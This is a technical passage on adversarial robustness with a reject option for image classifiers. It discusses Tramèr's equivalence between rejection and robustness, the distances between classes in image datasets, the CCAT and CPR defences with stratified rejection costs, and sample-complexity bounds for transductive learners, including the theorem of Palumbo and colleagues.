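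- For every z in U(x), the sets V(x) and Λ⁻¹(z) must intersect. A shared input has the correct label, so a constant label on Λ⁻¹(z) can only be the correct one. This covers exactly the inputs that a step in V followed by a step in Λ can reach.
- For the classifier to accept the clean input, Λ⁻¹(x) must lie inside V(x).

With V = Λ = U^{1/2}, the first condition holds by the definition of a root, and the second holds if the root is symmetric.

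Without symmetry, the classifier can reject clean inputs even when h correctly labels every input the adversary can reach. A threshold at 0.75 does this against the earlier adversary on the line, who can add up to 1.5 but never subtract. If the rejection rule uses the same set, the possible origins of +1 run from −0.5 to 1. This range crosses the threshold, so the classifier rejects the clean input +1. To avoid this, h must be correct on Λ⁻¹(x) as well as on the adversary's set. Palumbo and colleagues assume symmetry, U = U⁻¹, in their main theorem.

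With a wider rejection set, a weaker condition on h is enough to prevent accepted wrong labels. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) reject z unless h is constant on all of U⁻¹(z), so Λ is as large as the adversary's own set. The inputs checked then always include the clean input x, so any label the classifier gives to z must be the one h gives to x. If h is right at x, the classifier never accepts z with a wrong label, even if h has no margin there. But it will reject often. Blum and colleagues show that it answers on all of U(x) when h is constant on U⁻¹(U)(x), which is a ball of radius 2ε when U(x) is a norm ball of radius ε. This agrees with the rule for balls, since with r = ε, accepting everything up to ε requires a margin of 2ε, while accepting just the clean input requires a margin of ε.

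The converse construction requires Λ⁻¹(Λ)(x) to fit inside U(x). The classifier f receives some z in Λ(x) and searches Λ⁻¹(z) for an accepted input. That set contains the clean input x, and everything else the search can find lies in Λ⁻¹(Λ)(x). The condition always fails for an adversary who can only add. If Λ allows additions of up to s, adding and then subtracting can end up to s below x, and U(x) contains no points below x. The factor of two is then no longer an upper limit, which is how rejection could gain without bound in the earlier example with two features.

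### Why a metric is not enough

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric, but only the converse holds for every metric. Its proof uses only the triangle inequality and the symmetry of distance, while the first construction also needs midpoints.

The simplest counterexample has only two inputs, a and b, at distance 1. Both are clean, they have different labels, and they occur equally often. A classifier that labels both correctly has zero robust error at budget 1/2, because no other input lies within 1/2 of either. The theorem would then give a selective classifier with zero error at budget 1. But at that budget the adversary can replace a with b. If the classifier accepts b with its correct label, it mislabels the perturbed a, and if it rejects b, it rejects a clean input. Every selective classifier therefore has an error of at least 50 per cent. The one from the construction has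 100 per cent, because its search finds no second input and so it never rejects.

The problem remains when the input space contains other points besides a and b. Setting the distance between any two different vectors to 1 gives a valid metric on the whole input space, and under it every classifier that makes no clean errors is robust at 1/2. Much the same happens when an adversary may replace one word of a text, because a word can't be partly replaced. Robustness to half a word therefore only means accuracy on clean texts, and we can't infer from it what the classifier could withstand with a reject option.

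### The distance between classes as a ceiling

The two-input example also shows a limit that applies to every selective classifier, whether or not midpoints exist. If the adversary can turn a clean input into a clean input of another class, the classifier must fail on at least one of them. The budget therefore cannot exceed the distance from a clean input to the nearest clean input of another class. Without rejection, the limit is half that distance in any norm, because the adversary can move either input to the point midway between them.

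How high the ceiling is for real images is an empirical question. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). The smallest distances were:

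| Dataset | Between training images | Half of that (ceiling without rejection) | From test to training images | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is 0.212 apart, or about 54/255. At that distance, the budget could be at most 27/255 without rejection and 54/255 with it. The usual budget is 8/255. SVHN has the lowest limit, 0.047 (about 12/255) without rejection.

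The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few images. Yang and colleagues found one duplicate pair with different labels and one very noisy image among the 73,257 SVHN training images, and three such pairs and two noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. An image with two labels is at distance zero from another class, so no classifier can get both copies right at any budget. Leaving these pairs out is reasonable only if they are labelling mistakes.

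The ceilings could be lower for the underlying distribution, because adding more images can only reduce the smallest distance. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The typical separation thus seems to come mostly from images being far apart whatever their class, with only the smallest distances depending much on the true labels.

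Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes in a dataset are at least 2ρ apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within ρ of every clean input. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbation of size ρ leaves an input at most ρ from its own class and at least 2ρ − ρ = ρ from any other, so the input cannot end up closer to a wrong class, though there may be a tie at exactly ρ. Applying Tramèr's first construction to this classifier gives a selective classifier that withstands any perturbation smaller than 2ρ, which is the upper limit.

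That classifier uses the distance to every possible member of each class, but a learner has only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from all other classes and still be closer to one of them than to the training images of its own class, so a nearest-neighbour rule mislabels it. The separation shows only that a robust classifier exists. To check that ordinary networks can represent one, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images and reached 99.99 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. Without that access, the best of their networks reached 52 per cent.

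Claims are still worth checking against the ceiling. Tramèr cites a detector whose reported MNIST results imply at least 74 per cent robust accuracy with rejection at an ℓ₂ budget of 8.9. This budget is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of another class.

### What the constructions cost

The first construction lowers clean accuracy. It rejects every clean input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2, so the share of clean inputs it labels correctly equals the robust accuracy of h at ε/2. In his 2022 paper, Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy then achieved on CIFAR-10 without extra training data at about 79 per cent for perturbations of up to 4/255. A selective classifier built from a classifier with that accuracy would withstand 8/255 on 79 per cent of images, but it would reject or mislabel the other 21 per cent even with no adversary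 present. The converse construction does not lower clean accuracy, because f copies every label that g gives to a clean input.

Both constructions need a search that is intractable for deep networks. The first must check that no input in a ball has a different label, and the second must find an accepted input in a ball if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing a network's robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently on all networks. It adds that even approximations are hard to obtain.

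If the search is incomplete, f in the converse may miss the accepted inputs and fall back on a random label. In the first construction, a missed input makes the classifier accept something it should have rejected, possibly with a wrong label, so searching with ordinary attack methods gives no guarantee. Replacing the search with a certificate removes that danger, but the classifier then rejects more inputs, because a certificate can fail even when there is nothing for the search to find.

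Neither construction needs more training data, since both leave the trained model unchanged. Tramèr argues that this makes the equivalence informative despite the intractable search, because a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but loses accuracy on new ones. If that is right, a selective classifier that withstands ε should be about as hard to obtain as a classifier that withstands ε/2. Tramèr used this comparison to audit 14 published detectors. The argument does not extend to proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute, because a fast selective classifier would imply only a slow robust classifier, which such proofs allow.

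## Choosing which perturbed inputs may be rejected

A classifier that uses the full factor of two may reject even the smallest perturbation, and robust error with rejection does not count these rejections as errors. For example, a classifier on the line could accept only the exact numbers −1 and +1. It would have zero error at every budget below 2, but it would be useless with a real sensor, whose readings vary a little each time, because it would reject a harmless reading of 1.001.

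Rejection without a penalty can distort other measures too. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests whether a smoothed classifier resists attacks that extract information from its answers. The classifier had to return a label every time, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier refused to answer.

### How a network comes to reject almost everything

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduced CCAT, a training method that lowers a network's confidence on perturbed inputs so that a confidence threshold can reject them. Chen and colleagues tested a CCAT network on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82 per cent of clean images, and its robust accuracy with rejection (one minus the robust error with rejection) was 75.50 per cent, while all the other existing methods compared scored zero. But for 99.30 per cent of the test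 images, it rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02 (about 5/255).

The likely cause is the training target. Ordinary adversarial training asks for full confidence in the correct label on perturbed images as well as clean ones. CCAT asks for this only on clean images, which make up half of each batch. On the perturbed half, the target fades towards equal confidence in all K classes as the perturbation grows:

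target confidence in the correct label = λ + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ.

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, and for the ten classes of MNIST they trained with a budget of 0.3. The targets then work out as follows:

| Size of the perturbation | 0 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target confidence | 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The rejection threshold is set using only clean images, at the confidence that 99 per cent of the correctly classified ones reach. On SVHN this was about 0.6. With a similar threshold on MNIST, a network that matched its targets would accept changes of 0.004 and reject changes of 0.02. The measurements of Chen and colleagues fit this. They measured the share of images for which the network either rejected some perturbation up to a given size or accepted a wrong label for some perturbation up to 0.4. That share was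 25.2 per cent when the limit for rejections was 0.004 and 99.4 per cent when it was 0.02.

The fade is deliberately steep so that low confidence carries over to larger perturbations and to other norms. In the SVHN tests of Stutz and colleagues, with ℓ₂ perturbations of up to 2, CCAT had an error of 29.0 per cent and adversarial training 99.4 per cent, although both networks had trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. The CCAT figure may understate its error, since Chen and colleagues later reduced CCAT's robust accuracy on SVHN from 62.3 to 9.1 per cent with a stronger attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

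Low confidence between classes also protects clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues consider two clean points exactly ε apart with different labels. Adversarial training pushes the network to predict both labels with high confidence at the same points, so the network mislabels the rarer point even when it is clean, whereas CCAT labels both clean points correctly. This improves only clean error, because an adversary with budget ε can still turn one point into the other.

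CCAT's reported error is 5.7 per cent on MNIST-C, a set of MNIST images with blur, noise and other common corruptions. This figure covers only errors on accepted images, so a network that rejected most corrupted images could have the same score. The figure is therefore not enough to show that CCAT copes with natural variation.

### A cost that falls with the size of the perturbation

Chen and colleagues propose stratified rejection, in which the loss for rejecting an input depends on how far it is from the clean one. An accepted input has a loss of 1 if it is labeled incorrectly and 0 if it is labeled correctly, while rejecting a perturbation of size s has a loss of c(s). This loss cannot increase with s, because small perturbations should be easy to label correctly and large ones may be impossible. For each clean input, the adversary picks the perturbation within the budget that gives the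 highest loss. The total robust loss is the average of these highest losses over clean inputs.

They use two forms of c:

- The step cost is 1 for s ≤ α₀ε and 0 for anything larger, so rejection is free only beyond a fraction α₀ of the budget.
- The ramp cost is (1 − s/ε)^t. It falls from 1 at the clean input to 0 at the full budget, and falls faster for larger t.

The step cost gives robust error with rejection when α₀ = 0 and ordinary robust error when α₀ = 1. The constant cost that Kato and colleagues use in ATRO also fits the definition. For certified classifiers, Däubener and Krueger (2024) derive the two radii needed for a step cost in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*. Within the first radius, the classifier keeps its label and accepts the input, and within the second, it either keeps its label or rejects.

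Take the two points on the line again, with a budget of 1.5 and the threshold at 0. One selective classifier rejects inputs closer to 0 than 0.6, the other inputs closer than 0.9. Neither ever accepts a wrong label. The first starts to reject once the adversary has moved a point by more than 0.4, and the second once the move exceeds 0.1. Under the linear ramp (t = 1) these rejections cost 1 − 0.4/1.5 ≈ 0.73 and 1 − 0.1/1.5 ≈ 0.93. For comparison, the last row shows a classifier that never rejects and has its threshold at −0.6, where it protects one of the two points:

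| Classifier | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.2 | Ramp, t = 1 | Ramp, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects within 0.6 of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Rejects within 0.9 of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Never rejects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual error, in the first column, is the same for both selective classifiers. Under the linear ramp, the classifier that never rejects does better than both.

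The cost of a rejection is often unknown in advance, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve, E(α). This is the share of clean inputs for which the adversary can get a rejection within αε or an accepted wrong label within ε. If the cost c falls from 1 at the clean input to 0 at the full budget, the total robust loss is a weighted average of E. For the step cost, the loss is E(α₀). For the linear ramp, it is the area under the curve, and a ramp with a general t weights E(α) by t(1 − α)^(t−1). Anyone with the curve can work out the loss for their own cost without running the attacks again.

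### The best rejection radius for a given cost

Suppose the selective classifier rejects every input within r of a change of label. By the rule from the previous section, a clean input with margin m gets the correct label up to m − r and no accepted wrong label up to m + r. Its contribution to the loss then depends only on m:

- If m is below ε − r, it contributes at most 1, since the adversary may get a wrong label accepted.
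- If m is between ε − r and ε + r, it contributes c(m − r), the cost of the smallest perturbation that the classifier rejects.
- If m is above ε + r, it contributes nothing.

With p(m) for the density of margins, the loss is at most

L(r) = ∫₀^(ε−r) p(m) dm + ∫_(ε−r)^(ε+r) c(m − r)·p(m) dm.

Chen and colleagues prove this when there are two classes, the base classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, and r is at most ε/2. They state the formula as an equality, but it is safer to treat it as an upper bound, because a region of wrong labels can be thin enough for the classifier to reject all of it.

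Without rejection, the loss is the share of inputs with a margin below ε. A positive r lowers the loss on inputs with margins between ε − r and ε but raises it on those with margins between ε and ε + r, because the base classifier labelled all perturbations of the latter correctly and the selective classifier rejects some of them. Whether rejection reduces the total loss depends on how many inputs fall in each range.

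For a step cost, the best radius is r = (1 − α₀)ε/2, whatever the margins are. A larger radius causes rejections that cost 1, and a smaller one allows more wrong labels. With this radius, the classifier needs a margin of (1 + α₀)ε/2, so the gain from rejection shrinks from a factor of 2 to 2/(1 + α₀). In an example from the paper, every margin is at least 3ε/4. With r = ε/4, the classifier labels everything up to ε/2 correctly, and its loss is zero for any step cost with α₀ up to 1/2, ignoring ties.

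For a ramp cost, the best radius depends on the margins. As a worked case, suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, so that the loss without rejection is 0.5. The formula becomes

L(r) = ½·[1 − r/ε + (2r/ε)^(t+1)/(t + 1)],

which is smallest at r = (ε/2)·2^(−1/t). For a budget of 8/255 this gives:

| Cost of rejection | Best radius | Loss at the best radius | Loss at r = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
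| Step, α₀ = 0 | 4/255 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.5 | 2/255 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 2/255 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 2.8/255 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 3.4/255 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Under the linear ramp, the radius that gives the full factor of two is no better than having no reject option at all.

For a real network, one would use an attack to estimate the margins of some validation images, average the images' contributions to the loss at a range of radii, and choose the radius with the lowest loss. The result will be somewhat optimistic, because an attack can only overestimate a margin.

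### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Chen and colleagues turn the same rejection rule into a practical defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It works on top of any existing network:

1. Compute the network's label for the received input.
2. Starting from that input, take a fixed number of small steps that increase the network's loss for this label, and move back into the ball of radius r whenever a step leaves it.
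3. Compute the label at the end point. Reject if it differs from the first label, and otherwise answer with the first label.

The second step is projected gradient descent, a standard attack. It can miss a nearby input that gets a different label, so CPR has no guarantee. The search takes 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, which multiplies the computation for each answer by more than ten.

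Chen and colleagues chose a radius r at which CPR rejects about 1 per cent of correctly classified clean validation images on MNIST, and about 5 per cent on SVHN and CIFAR-10. This gave r = 0.1 on MNIST and r = 0.0055 (1.4/255) on the other two datasets. CPR does not use the cost of rejection, which they assume is unknown during training.

The base networks came from adversarial training and from TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against clean accuracy. The comparison included the same two kinds of network with a plain confidence threshold, CCAT, a network with an additional "reject" class, and one that learns a corrected confidence score. All thresholds aimed at the same clean rejection rates. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images per dataset, both at the training budget (0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on the others) and at a larger one (0.4 and 16/255). One group of attacks looked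 for small perturbations that the classifier rejects, another for perturbations that it accepts with a wrong label, and an image counted against the classifier if any attack succeeded. The attacks on CPR took its rejection step into account. Some of the total robust losses were:

| Dataset and budget | Cost | TRADES with confidence threshold | CCAT | TRADES with CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.926 | 0.042 |
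| MNIST, 0.3 | Ramp, t = 2 | 0.075 | 0.945 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.133 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Ramp, t = 2 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.208 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ramp, t = 2 | 0.503 | 0.984 | 0.438 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Ramp, t = 2 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.787 |

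On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report that CPR reduces the total robust loss by at least 7.3 per cent relative to the best other method, across the five costs in their main comparison. The smallest reduction is in the last row, and at 8/255 the reduction is at least 12.8 per cent. With the linear ramp, which they report separately, the reduction at 16/255 is only 5.8 per cent (0.800 against 0.849). They ran each experiment once. With 1,000 images, the sampling error of a loss near 0.8 is about 0.013, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain the gap, but another training run might give a different one. At a loss of 0.787, the adversary still succeeds on most images.

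The gain at the larger budget is much bigger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which the margin rule may explain. An MNIST network trained for a budget of 0.3 should have many margins just above 0.3, and a radius of 0.1 extends these to the larger budget of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a margin of 8/255 and a radius of 1.4/255 reach only 9.4/255, far below the larger budget of 16/255.

The MNIST figures also allow a check on the search. Without rejection, the TRADES network had a robust error of 10.7 per cent at 0.3, so with a perfect search, CPR's robust error with rejection should be at most 10.7 per cent at 0.4. It was 13.3 per cent, so either the search missed some nearby label changes or the attack at 0.3 missed some adversarial examples.

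CPR did worse than a confidence threshold on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 under the slower ramps, with a loss of 0.130 against 0.075 for t = 2 and 0.292 against 0.095 for t = 1. The base network failed on every image at a budget of 0.4, so most margins must lie between 0.3 and 0.4. CPR therefore starts to reject somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, where a rejection under the linear ramp still adds a loss of up to a third. Most of these images needed no reject option at a budget of 0.3, and CPR increased the loss on them.

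### When free rejection is reasonable

Rejection has a downside even in Chen and colleagues' self-driving example, because a person may need to step in if the car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. Whether that downside can be ignored depends on how it compares with the harm from a wrong label.

Suppose that rejecting any perturbed input incurs a constant loss κ, while a wrong label or a rejected clean input incurs a loss of 1. With margins spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, the loss at radius r is ½·[1 − (1 − 2κ)·r/ε]. For any κ below 1/2, the best radius is ε/2, as it is when κ = 0, and the loss there is 0.25 + κ/2. If a wrong label is a hundred times worse than a rejection (κ = 0.01), the loss is 0.255 instead of 0.25. Setting κ to zero is defensible in such a case because it barely changes the loss and doesn't change the best radius. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label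 Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which a learner facing a sequence of adversarially chosen inputs may never give a wrong label and the aim is to bound how often it abstains.

This argument assumes that perturbed inputs are rare. If every camera image differs a little from the stored test images, a classifier like the CCAT network on MNIST may reject most of what it receives, and even a small κ adds up over many rejections. The clean inputs used to measure the rejection rate should therefore include the ordinary noise the system will encounter in use.

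If rejecting a clean input also does little harm, ε/2 is no longer the natural limit on the radius. A radius of ε keeps the classifier from accepting wrong labels without requiring any margin, but with the same evenly spread margins the classifier would reject half of all clean inputs. A user who cannot quantify the harm of a rejection can limit rejections with a quota instead. Sournac and colleagues do this by minimising the error on accepted adversarial inputs while requiring the classifier to accept a chosen share of adversarial inputs.

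## What the data must satisfy for a learner to reach the guarantee

The budgets so far apply to a classifier whose margin is known. A learner has to find such a classifier from a limited number of examples, and it can fail even when a good one exists. Palumbo and colleagues claim that the option to reject triples the budget for a learner that sees the test inputs before it answers. Their proof assumes that the learner has found a suitable classifier, but in general one is certain to exist only at budgets that the learner could handle without rejecting.

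### VC dimension, sample complexity and OPT

The learner chooses from a class H of classifiers, which in this section give one of two labels. The more flexible the class, the more examples the learner needs to find a good classifier. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which label everything below some t negative and the rest positive, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can't label the left of two inputs positive and the right one negative. Intervals, which label the inside positive and the outside negative, have VC dimension 2.

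The sample complexity is the number n of training examples that a learner needs to keep its error below a chosen level β with probability at least 1 − γ. If there is no adversary and some classifier in H makes no errors, n grows roughly in proportion to VC/β.

With an adversary, the benchmark is the lowest robust error in the class:

OPT(U) = inf over h in H of Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

For the clean points −1 and +1 and the class of all thresholds, OPT is 0 at a budget of 0.9, achieved by the threshold at 0, and 1/2 at a budget of 1.5. The case OPT = 0 is called "realizable", and the case OPT > 0 is called "agnostic". For norm balls, the realizable case is a condition on margins. If one classifier in H has a margin of at least m at every clean input, then OPT is zero up to radius m, ties aside, and we say the data have margin m for this class. The two points above have margin 1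 for thresholds.

An ordinary, or inductive, learner fixes its classifier before it sees any test input. In earlier work, Montasser and colleagues proved that OPT(U) = 0 is enough for such a learner whenever the VC dimension is finite, but their error bound for n examples scales as 2^VC·log(n)/n. Ignoring constants, with a VC dimension of 10 the bound is above 1 for 10,000 examples, so it guarantees nothing, and reducing it to 1.5 per cent takes about 1.4 million examples.

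The exponential term in the sample bound comes from the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, and which can be almost as large as 2^(VC+1). Classes with a small dual dimension need far fewer examples. The bound is also only an upper bound, and a better learner or proof might avoid the exponential term.

### A learner that sees the test inputs

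A transductive learner receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs along with its training examples, and has to label only that batch. This suits a system that processes images overnight but not one that must answer each request immediately.

In the setting of Montasser and colleagues, nature draws n labelled training examples and n test inputs from the same distribution. The adversary knows all of them, their labels and the learner's method, and replaces each clean test input x with some z in U(x). The learner then looks for any classifier h in H that meets two requirements:

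- h gives the correct label to every training input and to everything in U⁻¹ of it.
- h gives a single label, right or wrong, to all of U⁻¹(z) for every test input z it received.

The learner labels the batch with any h it finds. For a norm ball of radius ε, the second requirement means that no label changes within ε of a received test input.

The error bound has a short proof. The clean input x always belongs to U⁻¹(z), so h gives x and z the same label. If h mislabels z, it also mislabels x, and it's enough to count errors on the clean test inputs. The 2n clean inputs are one random sample, split at random into a training half and a test half. Take any fixed labelling of them that contains k errors. The chance that all k errors land in the test half is at most 2^(−k). The classifiers in H can produce at most about (2n)^VC different labellings of 2n inputs, so the chance that any of them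 fits the training half perfectly and errs on more than a share β of the test half is at most

(2n)^VC · 2^(−βn).

Setting this equal to γ gives

β = (VC·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/γ))/n.

The adversary chooses perturbations after seeing the split, and h depends on them, but the bound still holds because it covers every labelling at once. With a VC dimension of 10, 10,000 examples and γ = 0.05, the error is at most 1.5 per cent.

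Montasser and colleagues also allow the adversary to perturb the training inputs, and they replace the VC dimension with a smaller dimension that depends on the perturbation set. This dimension counts only labellings that some classifier can produce while staying constant on each point's whole perturbation set. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only constant classifiers meet this condition, so the dimension is at most 1 however rich H is.

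### Why transduction alone needs U²

The proof shows that any classifier meeting both requirements is good. For such a classifier to exist whatever the adversary does, H must contain a classifier that is correct on U⁻¹(z) for every z in U(x). The union of these sets is U⁻¹(U)(x), which equals U²(x) when U is symmetric. The condition is therefore OPT(U²) = 0, which for norm balls means the data margin must be twice the budget.

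Suppose the budget on the line is 0.75. The training points alone require a threshold between −0.25 and 0.25. If the adversary moves a test input from −1 to −0.25, the learner must also keep the label constant from −1 to 0.5. This rules out all of these thresholds, including the one at 0, which would have labelled every perturbed input correctly. The threshold at 0 always meets both requirements only when the budget is below 0.5.

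It is an open question whether a better transductive learner could reach the guarantee assuming only OPT(U) = 0. Montasser and colleagues point to classes of VC dimension 1 where OPT(U) is 0 and OPT(U²) is 1. For these classes, finding a classifier whose label is constant around each test input no longer ensures that the labels are correct.

We also can't turn the transductive learner into an ordinary one by the standard method, which sets aside some training examples to stand in for the rest of the test batch. The learner needs perturbed versions of those examples, but no one has perturbed them. If it uses clean ones instead, the adversary can concentrate on the one actual test input. In a real batch, the adversary has to cause errors on many inputs with one set of perturbations that the learner can see.

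### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) combines transduction with rejection and puts no limit on the perturbations. The training inputs come from a distribution P, and the test inputs can be anything. The only link between them is a function f in H that correctly labels every training and test input.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h in the usual way. Then it looks for another classifier c in H that agrees with h on nearly all training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. The training data doesn't determine which of the two is right, so Rejectron rejects every input on which they differ. It repeats this search until it finds no such c.

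Suppose, for example, that a learner must learn an interval on the line and all its training inputs are negative. The positive interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner can ensure at most k errors by rejecting every gap that contains more than k test inputs and labelling everything else negative, since the true interval can lie in only one gap. Without the test inputs, the learner could not know which gaps to reject, and an adversary who finds a single misclassified input could fill the test set with copies of it.

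When the test inputs come from some distribution Q, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee with high probability that

(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted with a wrong label) ≤ about √(VC/n),

up to logarithmic factors. This closely resembles robust error with rejection. They prove a similar bound for an adversary who picks the test inputs one by one after seeing h. A parameter of the algorithm trades errors against rejections, and Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives the setting of about √(VC/n) that balances the two.

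The algorithm may reject a larger share of Q than of P. The difference is at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If P and Q have no inputs in common, this distance is 1, and the algorithm may reject the whole test set.

The square root also weakens the guarantee. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 examples, the version with the logarithm, √(VC·log₂(n)/n), is about 12 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for transduction alone. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than order √(VC/n) when P and Q may differ arbitrarily.

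To compare this guarantee with the others, Palumbo and colleagues translate the assumption about f into OPT(U) = 0. If the correct label of a perturbed input is that of the clean input it came from, f must label every point in U(x) correctly. On the line with a budget of 1.5, where OPT is 1/2, no such f exists. So the guarantee doesn't extend past the data margin, just as for an ordinary classifier, and the reject option doesn't double the budget. In return, the guarantee doesn't require the learner to know U, or U to have a root, symmetry or halfway points.

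### The conditions side by side

The table omits constants and the terms in γ. The column for the largest budget follows from adding radii and assumes norm balls and data with margin m.

| Setting | Realizable condition | Largest budget | Realizable error bound | Agnostic error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | OPT(U) = 0 | m | 2^VC·log(n)/n | OPT(U) + √(2^VC/n) |
| Transduction | OPT(U²) = 0 | m/2 | VC·log(n)/n | 2·OPT(U²) + √(VC/n) |
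| Rejection | OPT^rej(U) = 0 | 2m | 2^VC′·log(n)/n | OPT^rej(U) + √(2^VC′/n) |
| Transduction and rejection, arbitrary test inputs | OPT(U) = 0 | m | √(VC·log(n)/n) | 2·OPT(U) + 2√(2·OPT(I)) + √(VC·log(n)/n) |
| Transduction and rejection, limited perturbations | OPT(U^{2/3}) = 0, and the learner finds a solution | 3m/2 | VC·log(n)/n | 2·OPT(U^{2/3}) + √(VC/n) |

OPT^rej(U) is the lowest robust error with rejection in a class of selective classifiers, and OPT(I) is the lowest error with no adversary. VC′ measures the combined flexibility of the labelling and rejection rules. Palumbo and colleagues show that if the VC dimensions of the two kinds of rule add up to s, VC′ is at most of order s·log(s). The budget of 2m for rejection assumes that the class includes the selective classifiers that Tramèr's construction produces.

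In the rows without transduction, the error bound applies to any future input. In the transductive rows it applies to one batch.

None of these bounds explains how well deep networks perform. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, VC·log₂(2n)/n is below 1 only if the VC dimension is under about 3,000. Image networks have hundreds of thousands of weights or more, and the VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. The conditions on OPT are more useful because they show which budgets a learner might reach with enough data.

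### Palumbo and colleagues' theorem

The last row of the table is Theorem 4.1 of Palumbo and colleagues, which has four conditions beyond the usual ones that x belongs to U(x) and that training and test inputs come from the same distribution:

1. The perturbation set is symmetric, U = U⁻¹.
2. It has a cube root U^{1/3}.
3. OPT(U^{2/3}) = 0, where U^{2/3} stands for two steps of the cube root. For a ball of radius ε, some classifier in H must be correct within 2ε/3 of every clean input.
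4. The set of solutions that the learner constructs is not empty.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − γ, every selective classifier in the solution set has an error of at most (VC·log(2n) + log(1/γ))/n on the batch, whatever perturbations the adversary chose. Rejecting a test input counts as an error only if the adversary left it unchanged.

In the proof for a ball of radius ε, the adversary moves one clean test input x, with correct label y, to z.

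First, let q = x + (z − x)/3, the point a third of the way from x to z. It lies within ε/3 of x and within 2ε/3 of z.

Step 2 is to choose a base classifier. Suppose for the moment that the learner knows q for every test input. It picks an h in H that is correct within ε/3 of every training input and constant within ε/3 of every q. Condition 3 guarantees that such an h exists, because a classifier that is correct within 2ε/3 of x is also correct within ε/3 of q.

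Step 3 bounds the errors at the intermediate points. Finding h is the ordinary transductive problem with budget ε/3, with q treated as the perturbed input. The counting argument limits the share of test inputs for which h(q) is wrong.

*Step 4: add rejection.* Apply Tramèr's construction to h with a rejection radius of ε/3.

*Step 5: compare z with q.* Suppose h(q) = y. If the adversary did not change the input, then z, q and x coincide, h is constant within ε/3 of z, and the selective classifier accepts z and answers y. Otherwise, let p be the point two thirds of the way from x to z, which lies within ε/3 of both q and z. Since h is constant within ε/3 of q, h(p) = y. The search around z covers p, so the selective classifier either answers y or rejects z, as in the proof of the factor of two.

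So the selective classifier can err at z only if h errs at q, and the bound from step 3 carries over.

The perturbation thus splits into three equal parts. The transductive argument covers the part from x to q, the constant label around q covers q to p, and the rejection rule covers p to z.

### The comparison at a margin of 2ε

Palumbo and colleagues illustrate the gain with data of margin 2ε. Transduction alone requires a margin of twice the budget, so it can defend a budget of ε on this data. Their theorem requires a margin of only two thirds of the budget, which raises the budget that can be defended to 3ε.

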